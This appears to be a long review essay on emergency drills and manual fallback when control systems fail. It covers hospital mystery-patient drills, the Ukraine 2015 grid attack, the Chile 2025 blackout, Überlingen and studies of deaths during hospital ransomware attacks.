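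Earlier drills in New York had gone better. Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017), in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases*, sent actors to 49 emergency departments to pretend they had symptoms of measles or the respiratory disease MERS and a matching travel history. Staff masked and isolated them in 78% of 95 drills, compared with 55% in the 2026 study's emergency departments. The lack of a travel history in the 2026 study may explain some of the gap. That would fit Casner's finding that pilots struggle when a familiar emergency arrives in an unfamiliar form. But the hospitals, the diseases and the decade also differed.

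Success rates also depend on how researchers define success. Ali and Williams (2019) counted 49 successes in 50 drills at 41 community health centres in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, but either a mask or a referral to the medical team was enough to count as a success.

Facilities had volunteered for the 2026 drills, and their coordinators knew a drill was coming and received a one-page handout on bird flu. Front-desk staff may have heard about the drill too, so ordinary performance could be worse than 60%.

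None of these studies compared the drills with announced versions, so they can't show how much advance warning inflates the results. A health department could measure this by warning a randomly chosen half of its hospitals before their drills. If warning raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, the department would need about 82 drills in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The computers also worked throughout, so the drills tested whether staff recognised a problem, not whether they could manage without automation.

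### Two exercises and a bombing

It is harder to find out whether exercises improve the response to a real disaster, because few disasters happen soon enough after a relevant exercise. Manchester in 2017 was an exception. On 22 March, 108 health managers and clinicians worked through a mass-casualty attack in a tabletop exercise called Elsa. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded to a similar attack in real time and had to send 187 simulated casualties to suitable hospitals. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed treatment.

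Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing. Of the 20 who had attended only Socrates, 19 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop exercise. People who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than those who had not, but the two groups gave similar ratings to their own performance, the clarity of their roles and their organisation's communications.

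The study calls this "strong objective evidence", which overstates what a voluntary survey of people's opinions of their own work can show. The lack of difference is also only weak evidence against the exercises, because colleagues who had attended one guided those who hadn't.

The specific changes that 21 responders described in interviews are more convincing. The Socrates exercise had exposed trouble with blood supplies, which staff fixed before the attack. One doctor had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries and made different decisions that night as a result. Managers used a new, unfinished plan for dividing casualties between hospitals because it had worked in the exercise. All this happened within eight weeks, and one responder doubted whether the training would still have helped after six months.

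The police had also held an exercise in May 2016, a mock attack on a shopping centre. It overwhelmed the force duty officer, the inspector who takes charge in the first minutes, and the same role was overburdened in the real attack a year later. The public inquiry called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*, and Greater Manchester Police has admitted that it did not act on the lessons of earlier exercises. A more surprising exercise would not have helped, because the force did not fix the problem that this one had already revealed.

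Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service (GMFRS) reports that the emergency services set up a shared radio channel after the attack, and that their control rooms test it three times a day. It also reports that the services held a joint no-notice exercise in November 2017.

Wider research doesn't settle whether exercises improve real responses. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found that evaluation had been inconsistent and that little research linked exercise results to real capability. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* notes that countries which had exercised together credited this with improving their response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Yet participants in its own exercises rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, which is a main reason for holding them. A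 later review by Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, looks for ways to improve exercises rather than at whether they improve real responses.

### Plans that mainly reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke is sceptical of much of this activity. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska and surviving a nuclear war. Nobody had done these things on nearly the planned scale, so planners treated them as larger versions of things they understood, such as small spills. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents" and argued that their main effect was to persuade the public and regulators that experts had the danger under control.

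When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service for repairs. An announced drill could easily have missed this, because someone would have made sure the barge was ready beforehand.

Clarke's criticism applies best to organisations with no relevant experience, and a demanding drill can provide some. The Manchester casualty plan also began as an untried document, and an exercise gave managers a reason to trust it. But a scripted drill can make an unrealistic plan more persuasive by adding a record of success. One way to tell the two kinds of drill apart is to check what the organisation has changed as a result. If it has changed nothing in ten years, the drills were probably too easy.

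### Harm from drills and ways to limit it

Safety managers have good reasons to avoid no-notice drills. In December 2022, a children's psychiatric hospital in Michigan announced armed intruders over its loudspeakers without telling most staff or patients that this was a drill. Terrified people called the police, who arrived armed. The state later agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit over the drill. Besides the risk of injury and distress, live drills take staff away from real work. People who feel tricked may become less willing to admit mistakes, and they may react slowly to the next alarm if they suspect another test. Nobody seems to have counted how often drills do harm, so managers must weigh a few serious cases against benefits that are also poorly measured.

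Organisers can avoid much of this by announcing a window instead of a date. Staff told that a drill will come sometime in the next three months have fair warning, but managers can't afford to put extra people on every shift for that long. The hospital drills used a variant in which coordinators knew about the drill and front-line staff were not supposed to.

Organisers can also tell people that an event is a drill without telling them what it will involve. A message beginning with the word "exercise" would have prevented the panic at the Michigan hospital. The drawback is that a drill labelled this way cannot test whether people believe an alarm. For manual reversion that is often a small loss, since most of the difficulty comes after people accept that the system is down.

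Teams can make drills harder in stages. A team might talk through a failure, rehearse it on a simulator, work without one screen on a quiet afternoon, and later work without the whole system on a busy shift. Netflix practised losing single servers before it practised losing a whole region.

Every live drill also needs an abort rule and someone who is not part of the response with the authority to use it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began as a planned test of whether a slowing turbine could power the plant's pumps during a loss of electricity. The operators went ahead even though the reactor's output had fallen to less than a third of the test plan's minimum. Under a firm rule to stop whenever conditions left the planned range, the test would not have started.

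### Choosing between types of drill

The table compares the four main options for an organisation that wants to practise manual reversion.

| Drill | What it tests | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Whether people know the plan and agree on who decides | Hands-on skill, working equipment, real staffing and speed | A few hours of meeting time, even for a large group |
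| Scripted simulator | Whether people can carry out a known procedure | Whether they would recognise the problem, and any work outside the simulated room | A simulator, instructors and time off normal duties |
| Surprise simulator | Diagnosis and choice of response as well | Faults that the simulator can't reproduce, real fear and everyday staffing | The same, plus a steady supply of new scenarios that nobody leaks |
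| Live no-notice | The staff, tools, information and authority actually available that day | Failures too dangerous to create, and outages longer than organisers dare to run | Disrupted service, some risk of injury and lost trust, and a separate safety team |

A live drill gives the most accurate result, but only for the shift on duty. An organisation that runs three shifts a day and holds one live drill a year tests one shift in 1,095. Several short drills, including some at night and at weekends, would probably reveal more than one large exercise on a weekday morning.

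## Case reports: what people did when control systems failed

Organisers end a drill before the staff are exhausted or the batteries run flat, but a real failure can continue past that point. The results of real failures vary widely. Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand within hours, while a control room in Zurich working in degraded mode failed to prevent a collision that killed 71 people.

### Ukraine, 2015

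On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a case study from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment. E-ISAC and SANS, an electricity industry security centre and a training institute that analysed the attack together, explain that an early figure of about 80,000 dates from before it emerged that the attackers had hit three companies.

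The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), university lecture notes, describes how they wiped workstations, corrupted the converters that linked substation equipment to the network, and altered backup power supplies so that they would fail. They flooded call centres with fake calls so that customers could not report outages.

Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The high-voltage network still had power, so they didn't have to restart a dead grid (a black start), which would have been much harder. On average, each substation served at most about 4,500 of the affected customers, so one crew could reconnect a small town by closing the right breakers.

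The blackout was short, but the companies had to work without much of their automation for far longer. More than two months later, all three were still operating under constraints, according to NDTV and a US government statement quoted by the security company Tripwire. LMU says the computer systems took "months" to recover fully. It is unclear when the companies could rely on remote control again, or how many substations they kept staffed until then. NATF's warning that staff can't keep up manual operation indefinitely applies here.

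It is also unclear whether the crews had practised for a cyberattack. They may not have needed to, because closing a breaker on site is ordinary work for a field crew. They also needed a grid that could be operated by hand, and LMU credits a design that allowed manual override. The Ukrainian case is therefore good evidence for keeping manual controls in working order, but weak evidence that drills preserve rarely used skills.

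The law firm Hunton, summarising the industry report, says the attackers spent about six months on reconnaissance without being detected. CyOTE traces the first deceptive emails to May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. Either period gave the attackers time to learn how the companies would try to recover. A fallback plan that depends on a call centre and backup power supplies has to allow for an attacker who disables those too.

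### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Manual reversion worked well in some parts of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro and badly in others. On the night of 18 March 2019, ransomware began encrypting files on computers across the company, which had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro cut its plants off from the network, told staff to work by hand where they could, and refused to pay the attackers.

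Within days, Hydro reported that its power stations, bauxite operations and smelters were producing as usual, though the smelters needed more manual work. Extruded Solutions, the division that presses aluminium into shapes for other manufacturers, was running at about half its normal output two days after the attack. After a week it had reached 70% to 80%, but its building products unit was still almost at a standstill. The company estimated that the first full week had cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly in Extruded Solutions.

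Missing information probably explains much of the difference. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and its staff can observe the process directly. An extrusion plant makes many different shapes to order, so without the order system its workers may know how to run the press but not which shape to make, how many or for whom.

There is little public evidence that Hydro had rehearsed losing its computers everywhere at once. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help run some plants the old way, while many other production lines stopped. A company can rely on retirees only while those who remember the old way are alive and willing to return, which is the generational problem Bainbridge described.

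Hydro traced the break-in to an infected email from a trusted customer, which an employee had opened months earlier. The main evidence on why some plants coped better than others is the company's own output figures. These compare businesses with different products and computer systems, so they can't isolate the effect of workers' skill.

### Chile, 2025

The blackout of 25 February 2025 affected almost all of Chile and tested a grid company's staff and backups at the same time. *EAF 089 2025* (2025), the national grid coordinator's failure study, reports that breakers on a main transmission line opened at 15:15:41 although the line had no fault. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a conference presentation by one of the coordinator's managers, attributes this to manual work on a communications module in the line's protection system. The grid split in two, and both parts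 collapsed within minutes.

Transelec, one of the largest transmission companies, then lost its control systems as well. Velar lists it as the company in charge of restoration in 9 of the country's 17 restoration areas, so the loss mattered far beyond its own equipment. A letter that Transelec (2025) sent to the coordinator six days later gives the times:

| Time | What happened at Transelec |
|---|---|
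| 15:16 | The main control building lost power. Faulty batteries could not keep SCADA running, and the backup generator did not start automatically. The direct phone lines also failed |
| 15:20 | Staff started the generator by hand and restored part of the building's power. The direct lines began to work intermittently |
| 17:36 | Staff switched SCADA over to the backup control centre |
| 17:39 | SCADA was available again and connected to the national coordinator |
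| 17:55 | The direct phone lines were fully working |

Staff made up for the failed automatic start within four minutes, but restarting the software took far longer. At the backup centre, a problem with the sequence of commands kept them from starting SCADA. They lacked the knowledge that afternoon to bring the centre into service quickly and had to contact the manufacturer in the United States.

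Meanwhile, Transelec's substation staff used the local controls, and mobile and satellite phones replaced the direct lines. The company says the staff connected several power plants this way before SCADA returned.

Transelec and the coordinator disagree about whether the loss of SCADA delayed the recovery. Velar says it did and that it lasted three hours, though Transelec's times give 2 hours and 23 minutes. Transelec denies that the loss caused any delay. It argues that its staff could operate the substations without SCADA, that it was in constant contact with the coordinator, and that full supply returned only several hours after SCADA did.

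The last argument is weak, because a restart proceeds in stages and early delays hold up every later stage. If working without SCADA had halved the speed of restoration for those 143 minutes, supply would have returned about 70 minutes later, even though the restoration continued for hours after SCADA came back. Transelec also says in its letter that staff could operate the substations if they received the necessary instructions. Those instructions depended on people who could not see the network and whose direct phone lines worked only intermittently.

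Velar's claim has problems too. The presentation gives no estimate of the delay, and it lists other causes, including black-start plants that failed to connect to the grid and SCADA failures in other restoration centres. The coordinator was not neutral, since the electricity regulator brought charges against it and eight companies over the blackout.

The coordinator commissioned the American consultancy Quanta Technology to carry out a technical audit of Transelec's systems, and a public version of the final report came out later, as Global Transmission confirms. *Apagón 25F*, the running coverage by the Chilean newspaper La Tercera, quotes the audit's finding that the required tests would have revealed potential weaknesses in the control building's power supply if anyone had carried them out. This suggests that the failures were not just bad luck. The finding concerns only why the backups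 failed. The loss of SCADA most likely delayed the restoration, but nobody has shown by how much.

The audit is also relevant to whether Transelec had practised. A full test that cut the building's normal power supply could have revealed the weak batteries and the generator fault, and a rehearsed switch to the backup centre might have exposed the software problem. Transelec replaced the batteries two days after the blackout and corrected the generator's controls. According to the broadcaster TVR, the regulator fined two other companies, CGE Transmisión and Engie, the equivalent of more than 4 billion pesos each for failing to maintain their SCADA backup installations.

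The restoration in Chile partly supports what eight North American grid companies told regulators in 2017. The companies had said they could carry out restoration steps without SCADA, and staff in Chile did carry out some. The companies had also worried that mobile and satellite phones might be overloaded in a large event, but Transelec says its phones of both types kept working.

### Überlingen, 2002

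Working in degraded mode can itself be hazardous. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were under the control of the Zurich control centre, run by the Swiss company Skyguide. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

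At the start of the night, the Zurich centre's radar was running in what the centre called "fallback mode" because technicians had taken equipment out of service for planned maintenance. According to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the system no longer matched radar targets to flights automatically or displayed a visual warning when two aircraft were on course to come too close. To compensate, the centre had raised the minimum distance between aircraft from 5 nautical miles to 7.

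The main phone system was also off for maintenance, and someone had programmed the backup incorrectly, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. About 20 minutes before the collision, one of the two controllers on duty went to rest because traffic was light. The other had to cover two workstations with different radio frequencies and was busy at one of them with an aircraft approaching Friedrichshafen.

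RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* describes how controllers at Karlsruhe, in Germany, saw a Tupolev and a Boeing converging but could not reach Zurich by the usual phone link. The Zurich controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended.

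The extra separation was a poor substitute for the missing warning. Two jets flying at 450 knots on courses at right angles approach each other at about 636 knots, or 10.6 nautical miles a minute. At that speed, an extra 2 miles adds about 11 seconds, whereas the warning at Karlsruhe came about two minutes before the collision. A larger margin also helps only if somebody is watching the screen, and the controller had to keep turning away from it.

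The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending after their onboard system had instructed them to climb. The underlying causes it found were ambiguous international rules about which instruction pilots should follow and a management that had long tolerated having a single controller on duty at night. The degraded mode was therefore one of several contributors, and the pilots could still have avoided the collision if both crews had followed their onboard systems.

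It is hard to tell how well Zurich's controllers had practised working in fallback mode. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management. But practice would not have given a controller working alone a working phone or a colleague at the second workstation. The grid companies plan to use more people if they lose SCADA, whereas the Zurich centre continued with fewer people after losing its warning display and phones.

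Planned maintenance at least gives managers time to prepare. They can check what else will be out of service that night, test the backup phone before switching off the main one, and bring in another controller. If they can't do these things, they can postpone the work or accept fewer flights.

### November 2026: a day without email and a halt to departures

Two large American failures, one day apart, involved much less manual reversion. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service went down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the failure affected users in 74 countries. The outage also disrupted other services, including Teams and the AI assistant Copilot.

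In a post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames the outage on a hidden defect in the version of Windows that ran the email service's gateway servers. An update in July had introduced the defect, but it caused no trouble until planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use had reached its daily peak. The servers then stopped responding. Microsoft says they would have coped with all three conditions together without the defect.

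Microsoft's main fallback was another set of machines, to which the system automatically moved traffic when servers failed. This works well when one server breaks, but it left the spare capacity exposed to common-cause failure, because when many servers share a defect, the extra load can bring down the next ones too.

Nobody could deliver email by hand on that scale, so customers had to phone, use other services or wait. According to Office Watch, no email was lost, so waiting was reasonable for much of the work. There seems to be no systematic evidence of what customers did that day, or whether those who had planned for an outage did better.

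At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, the FAA's communications network became unstable at 17 of its 22 en route centres, which mainly handle high-altitude traffic. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) describes intermittent gaps in radio and radar. The government halted departures nationwide, and normal traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026).

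The FAA's nationwide ground stop was a safe stop, but it could apply only to aircraft on the ground. About 3,500 were already in the air, and pilots and controllers landed them all safely despite unreliable communications. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) lists the normal backups, which include spare radio transmitters and receivers and alternative frequencies. The FAA says switching to a backup radio seldom takes more than 60 seconds, but this figure describes a typical outage, not one that affects 17 centres.

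The FAA's standard manual for pilots includes procedures for losing radio contact, and the transportation secretary called the ones used that day "well-known". It is less clear how recently the controllers had practised for a failure on this scale. They had one great advantage over the controller in Zurich, which was that departures had been halted, so every landing left them with less traffic to handle.

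The network contractor, L3Harris (2026), says an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre, flooded the network with messages. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from two sites, in Arkansas and Texas. The head of the FAA told Congress that the trouble had begun weeks earlier, on 21 October, when a technician tried to install new equipment at the Arkansas site (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

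All the main accounts of the cause come from organisations with something at stake. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied a device that L3Harris had installed, says the device worked exactly as configured. The government stresses the age of the network while asking for US$50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The organisations agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network but dispute who should have prevented it.

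The stop was safe but disruptive. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it lasted less than five hours but disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days, because airlines had to get aircraft and crews back to where they were needed. Estimates of cancellations range from nearly 10,000 to more than 12,000. The country can probably tolerate this disruption because such stops are rare. The one in November was the first since January 2023 and only the second since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

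Failures caused by routine changes may become more common, because AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that companies have to install far more fixes. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) notes that the organisations hit by outages that month said their own work on live systems had caused them, in one case a disaster recovery test. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a senator's office linked badly installed fixes to outages at several banks and the National Security Agency.

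### What case reports leave out

Manual reversion may work much more often than it does in published cases, because a company that loses its screens for an hour and copes well by phone has little reason to publish anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff handle 90 of 100 failures smoothly and 10 badly, and that 2% of the smooth cases and 80% of the bad ones lead to a public report. Bad cases would then make up about 82% of the reports, although they were only 10% of the failures.

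The bias can also favour manual work, because companies like to describe how their staff rescued the situation. In Chile, for example, the claim that manual work caused no delay came from the company whose backups had failed. A regulator could reduce both biases by requiring a short report whenever a control system is lost for longer than a set time, whatever the outcome.

Even a complete set of reports would not show what better-trained staff would have done. In Ukraine, crews succeeded at a task they probably did often. At Transelec, practice might have helped staff restore SCADA sooner. In Zurich, a well-drilled controller might have noticed the conflict earlier, or might have been just as busy at the other workstation.

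Investigators could learn more from failures that affect many similar workplaces at once. The November network fault made 17 air traffic centres unstable on the same afternoon, and their controllers had presumably practised for such a loss at different times. The FAA could compare training records with what happened at each centre, including how long controllers took to switch to backup radios and how often aircraft came too close together. The comparison would include centres where everything went well, but 17 centres are too few to detect a small benefit from practice, and the fault may have affected some more severely than others.

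## Hospitals without their computers: incident reports and patient outcomes

Hospitals lose the use of their computers often enough for researchers to make comparisons that they can't make with 17 air traffic centres, and hospitals record whether each patient survived. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much harm a computer failure does, but they know far less about whether practising for one reduces that harm.

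### Working on paper

Modern hospitals keep patients' histories, doctors' orders, test results and drug charts in an electronic health record, and staff call any period without it "downtime". Short, planned downtime can cause little disruption. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning. Staff could still look up records in a separate emergency program, and they used another program to issue 22 orders for drugs and tests. Orders took an average of just under 19 minutes to complete.

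A cyberattack can remove the emergency copy as well. Hospital plans typically assume that at least a read-only copy of the records will survive, as Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime*, point out. At Hillel Yaffe, a 546-bed hospital in Israel, ransomware locked every computer on 13 October 2021. Abbou, Kessel and colleagues (2024), in *When all computers shut down*, describe how staff coped:

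| What the computers normally provided | What staff did instead |
|---|---|
| Patients' histories | Used laptops with mobile connections to reach a national record-sharing system |
| Orders and notes | Wrote them by hand and kept them in a binder for each patient |
| Blood tests | Labelled tubes by hand, carried them to the laboratory and took results by phone |
| Scans | Photographed the images with smartphones |
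| Outpatient lists | Treated whoever arrived |
| Newborns' identity tags | Had two midwives check each handwritten label |

The hospital also cut its workload by postponing elective procedures, running only critical blood tests and asking ambulances to take less serious trauma cases elsewhere. Over the following weeks it averaged 143 operations a week, compared with 243 in the same period of 2019, while the number of births did not change significantly. Full recovery took eight weeks. Staff then had to add all their handwritten records to the restored system, mostly by scanning them.

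Moving patients onto paper creates errors. At King's College Hospital in London, staff transferred 47 critical-care patients to paper drug charts during an unplanned downtime. Mehta and colleagues, in an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), counted 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts.

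Many younger staff have never worked on paper. The share of US hospitals with electronic records rose from 72% in 2011 to 96% in 2015, so a nurse who qualified after that may never have written out a drug chart, filled in a laboratory request form or labelled a blood tube by hand. Nurses told Larsen's team that they had no formal training for downtime and relied on senior colleagues who remembered paper. Those colleagues had to help everyone else as well as do their own work. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, describes the same difficulty among junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems.

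Some of the work is impossible to do by hand, however well staff have practised. The laboratory that Larsen's team studied can process about 6,000 tests an hour, and only 15% of them normally need manual work. Without its computers, they all do, which increases the manual work nearly sevenfold. During a ransomware attack in 2016, doctors and nurses kept ordering tests as usual because many didn't realise this. The recorded time per test rose by an average of 20 minutes, or 62%, but laboratory staff had rarely written down when they passed on a result, and interviews suggested that the real delays ran to several hours. Training doctors to order fewer tests during an outage might therefore help the laboratory more than training its own staff to work faster.

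### What incident reports reveal

In an earlier study, Larsen and other colleagues searched 80,381 patient-safety reports from a large US health system and found 76 that explicitly described an incident during downtime. Nearly half (37) concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medication. Davis reports in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says* that staff often had to retake patients' samples because they had lost track of which sample belonged to whom. Results also arrived late, and some patients received the wrong drug or dose.

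In 35 of the 76 incidents (46%), the hospital had no downtime procedure for the task or staff had not followed it. Staff successfully followed a procedure in only 21 (28%). The other 20 reports apparently contained too little information to tell.

These figures don't show that following a procedure prevents harm, because nobody counted how often staff followed procedures when nothing went wrong. Excluding the unclear reports, staff had followed the procedure in 21 of 56 incidents (37.5%). If they also followed it in 37.5% of the tasks that went well, following it made no difference. If they followed it in 80% of those tasks, the odds of an incident were nearly seven times higher when they didn't follow it. People often use these figures to call for more drills, and the team itself said few organisations practised their procedures.

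The small total isn't reassuring either. Staff usually report incidents through the same computers that have failed, as one study in Straw's review notes, and some wrote on social media that they had been afraid to report problems during an attack.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Death records don't depend on anyone deciding to file a report. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of US ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

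Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would mislead, because attacked hospitals turn some patients away. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers needed to know how large that difference normally is. They calculated:

effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

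*A*₁ is the death rate among patients who were in the attacked hospitals when the attack began. *A*₀ is the rate among patients whom the same hospitals had admitted in the previous five weeks and discharged before the attack. *C*₁ and *C*₀ are the corresponding rates for the same dates at similar hospitals in the same state but in a different local market.

Before adjustment for patients' age, illnesses and treatment, the difference was about 2.8 percentage points at the comparison hospitals and 4.0 at the attacked ones, so the attack seemed to add about 1.2 points. After adjustment, Neprash and colleagues estimated the increase at 1.27 points. Compared with the average death rate of 3.74%, that is a rise of about a third, or one extra death for every 79 patients. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points.

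Hospital admissions and visits fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Straw and colleagues cite the study's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, about one a month. The total for all patients would be higher.

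The design is strong because hospitals can't foresee an attack and change which patients they have in bed. The researchers also found nothing about a hospital's recent patients or death rate that predicted when an attack would come. But the size of the effect is uncertain. With a standard error of 0.44 points, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Without the two largest attacks, the main estimate falls to 1.15 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level. The two comparison groups give similar estimates, but they don't independently confirm the result because both calculations use the same patients from the attacked hospitals.

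The earlier version estimated an increase of only 0.77 points, probably in part because it used a broader group of comparison hospitals. It also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some patients may have died sooner than they otherwise would have, or in hospital instead of elsewhere. There is good evidence that attacks increase deaths in hospital, but weaker evidence on how many people die because of them.

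Studies of other failures have found no change in deaths. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 80 British hospitals, and researchers found no difference in mortality that week, but the attack lasted less than 24 hours. Another study in Straw's review compared whole years with and without an attack and also found no difference. That method would miss even a large effect, because a one-third rise in deaths lasting two weeks raises the annual rate by only about 1.3%.

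Ordinary downtime seems to do less damage than an attack. *Clinical impact of intraoperative electronic health record downtime on surgical patients* (Harrison, Siwani and Pickering, 2019) studied operations that overlapped with downtime. Becker's Hospital Review's *How EHR downtime affects clinical outcomes* reports that downtime of an hour or more had no effect on deaths within 30 days. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* cites figures, apparently from the same study, of 10% more time in the operating room and a 4% longer stay afterwards.

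### Neighbouring hospitals

Patients whom an attacked hospital turns away have to go somewhere. In May 2021, ransomware hit four hospitals in San Diego County, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, compared two nearby emergency departments before and during the attack:

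| | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |
| Median time to a brain scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes |

The departments kept up with suspected strokes even though confirmed cases more than doubled, but other patients waited longer or gave up waiting. The study had no comparison county, so some of the increase could have had other causes. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found a smaller shift across California. HealthDay's *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (2024) reports that the increase in emergency visits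 at nearby hospitals peaked at 7.1% in the third week.

Evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals is mixed. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable increase among patients already in those hospitals, but their estimate for the nearest ones is too imprecise to rule out a rise of nearly one percentage point. A study of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests, cited by Straw and colleagues, found that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that had been attacked. This steep fall probably reflects small numbers as well as real harm, since one survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%.

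Diverting ambulances amounts to a partial safe stop, and it depends on another hospital being close enough. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times further away for rural hospitals than for urban ones. Rural staff may therefore need more practice at working on paper.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware, so they could see which stopped responding (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

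The researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. Of the hospital services whose recovery they timed, about 58% were back within six hours and 8% took more than two days.

The scans could not show what happened on the wards. A system that stops responding to outside scans may still work inside the hospital, and some hospitals may have lost internal systems that the scans couldn't reach. The sample also included only organisations using one major brand of health record software. No study of the failure's effect on patient outcomes seems to have been published by late 2026.

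### Whether practice reduces the harm

There also appears to be no published study that relates hospitals' downtime drills or written plans to patient outcomes. This is the main gap in the hospital evidence, because researchers have reasonable estimates of the harm from losing the computers but no estimate of how much of that harm practice would prevent.

The closest studies don't answer that question. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a German university hospital that spent eight months examining every process that depended on computers and writing paper alternatives. Its pharmacy, laboratory, radiology department and computer centre then rehearsed a 72-hour failure. Most participants (85%) found the exercise useful, but their ratings don't show whether patients would be safer. The rehearsed failure was also much shorter than the average downtime after a successful attack,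 which *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts at more than 24 days.

*Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot of four linked intensive-care scenarios in which doctors had to treat patients during a cyberattack. Its main aim was to raise awareness. Hillel Yaffe had planned for and simulated a computer shutdown before it had a real one, but no comparable hospital without that preparation lost its computers at the same time. In the New York hospital drills with actors, the computers stayed on.

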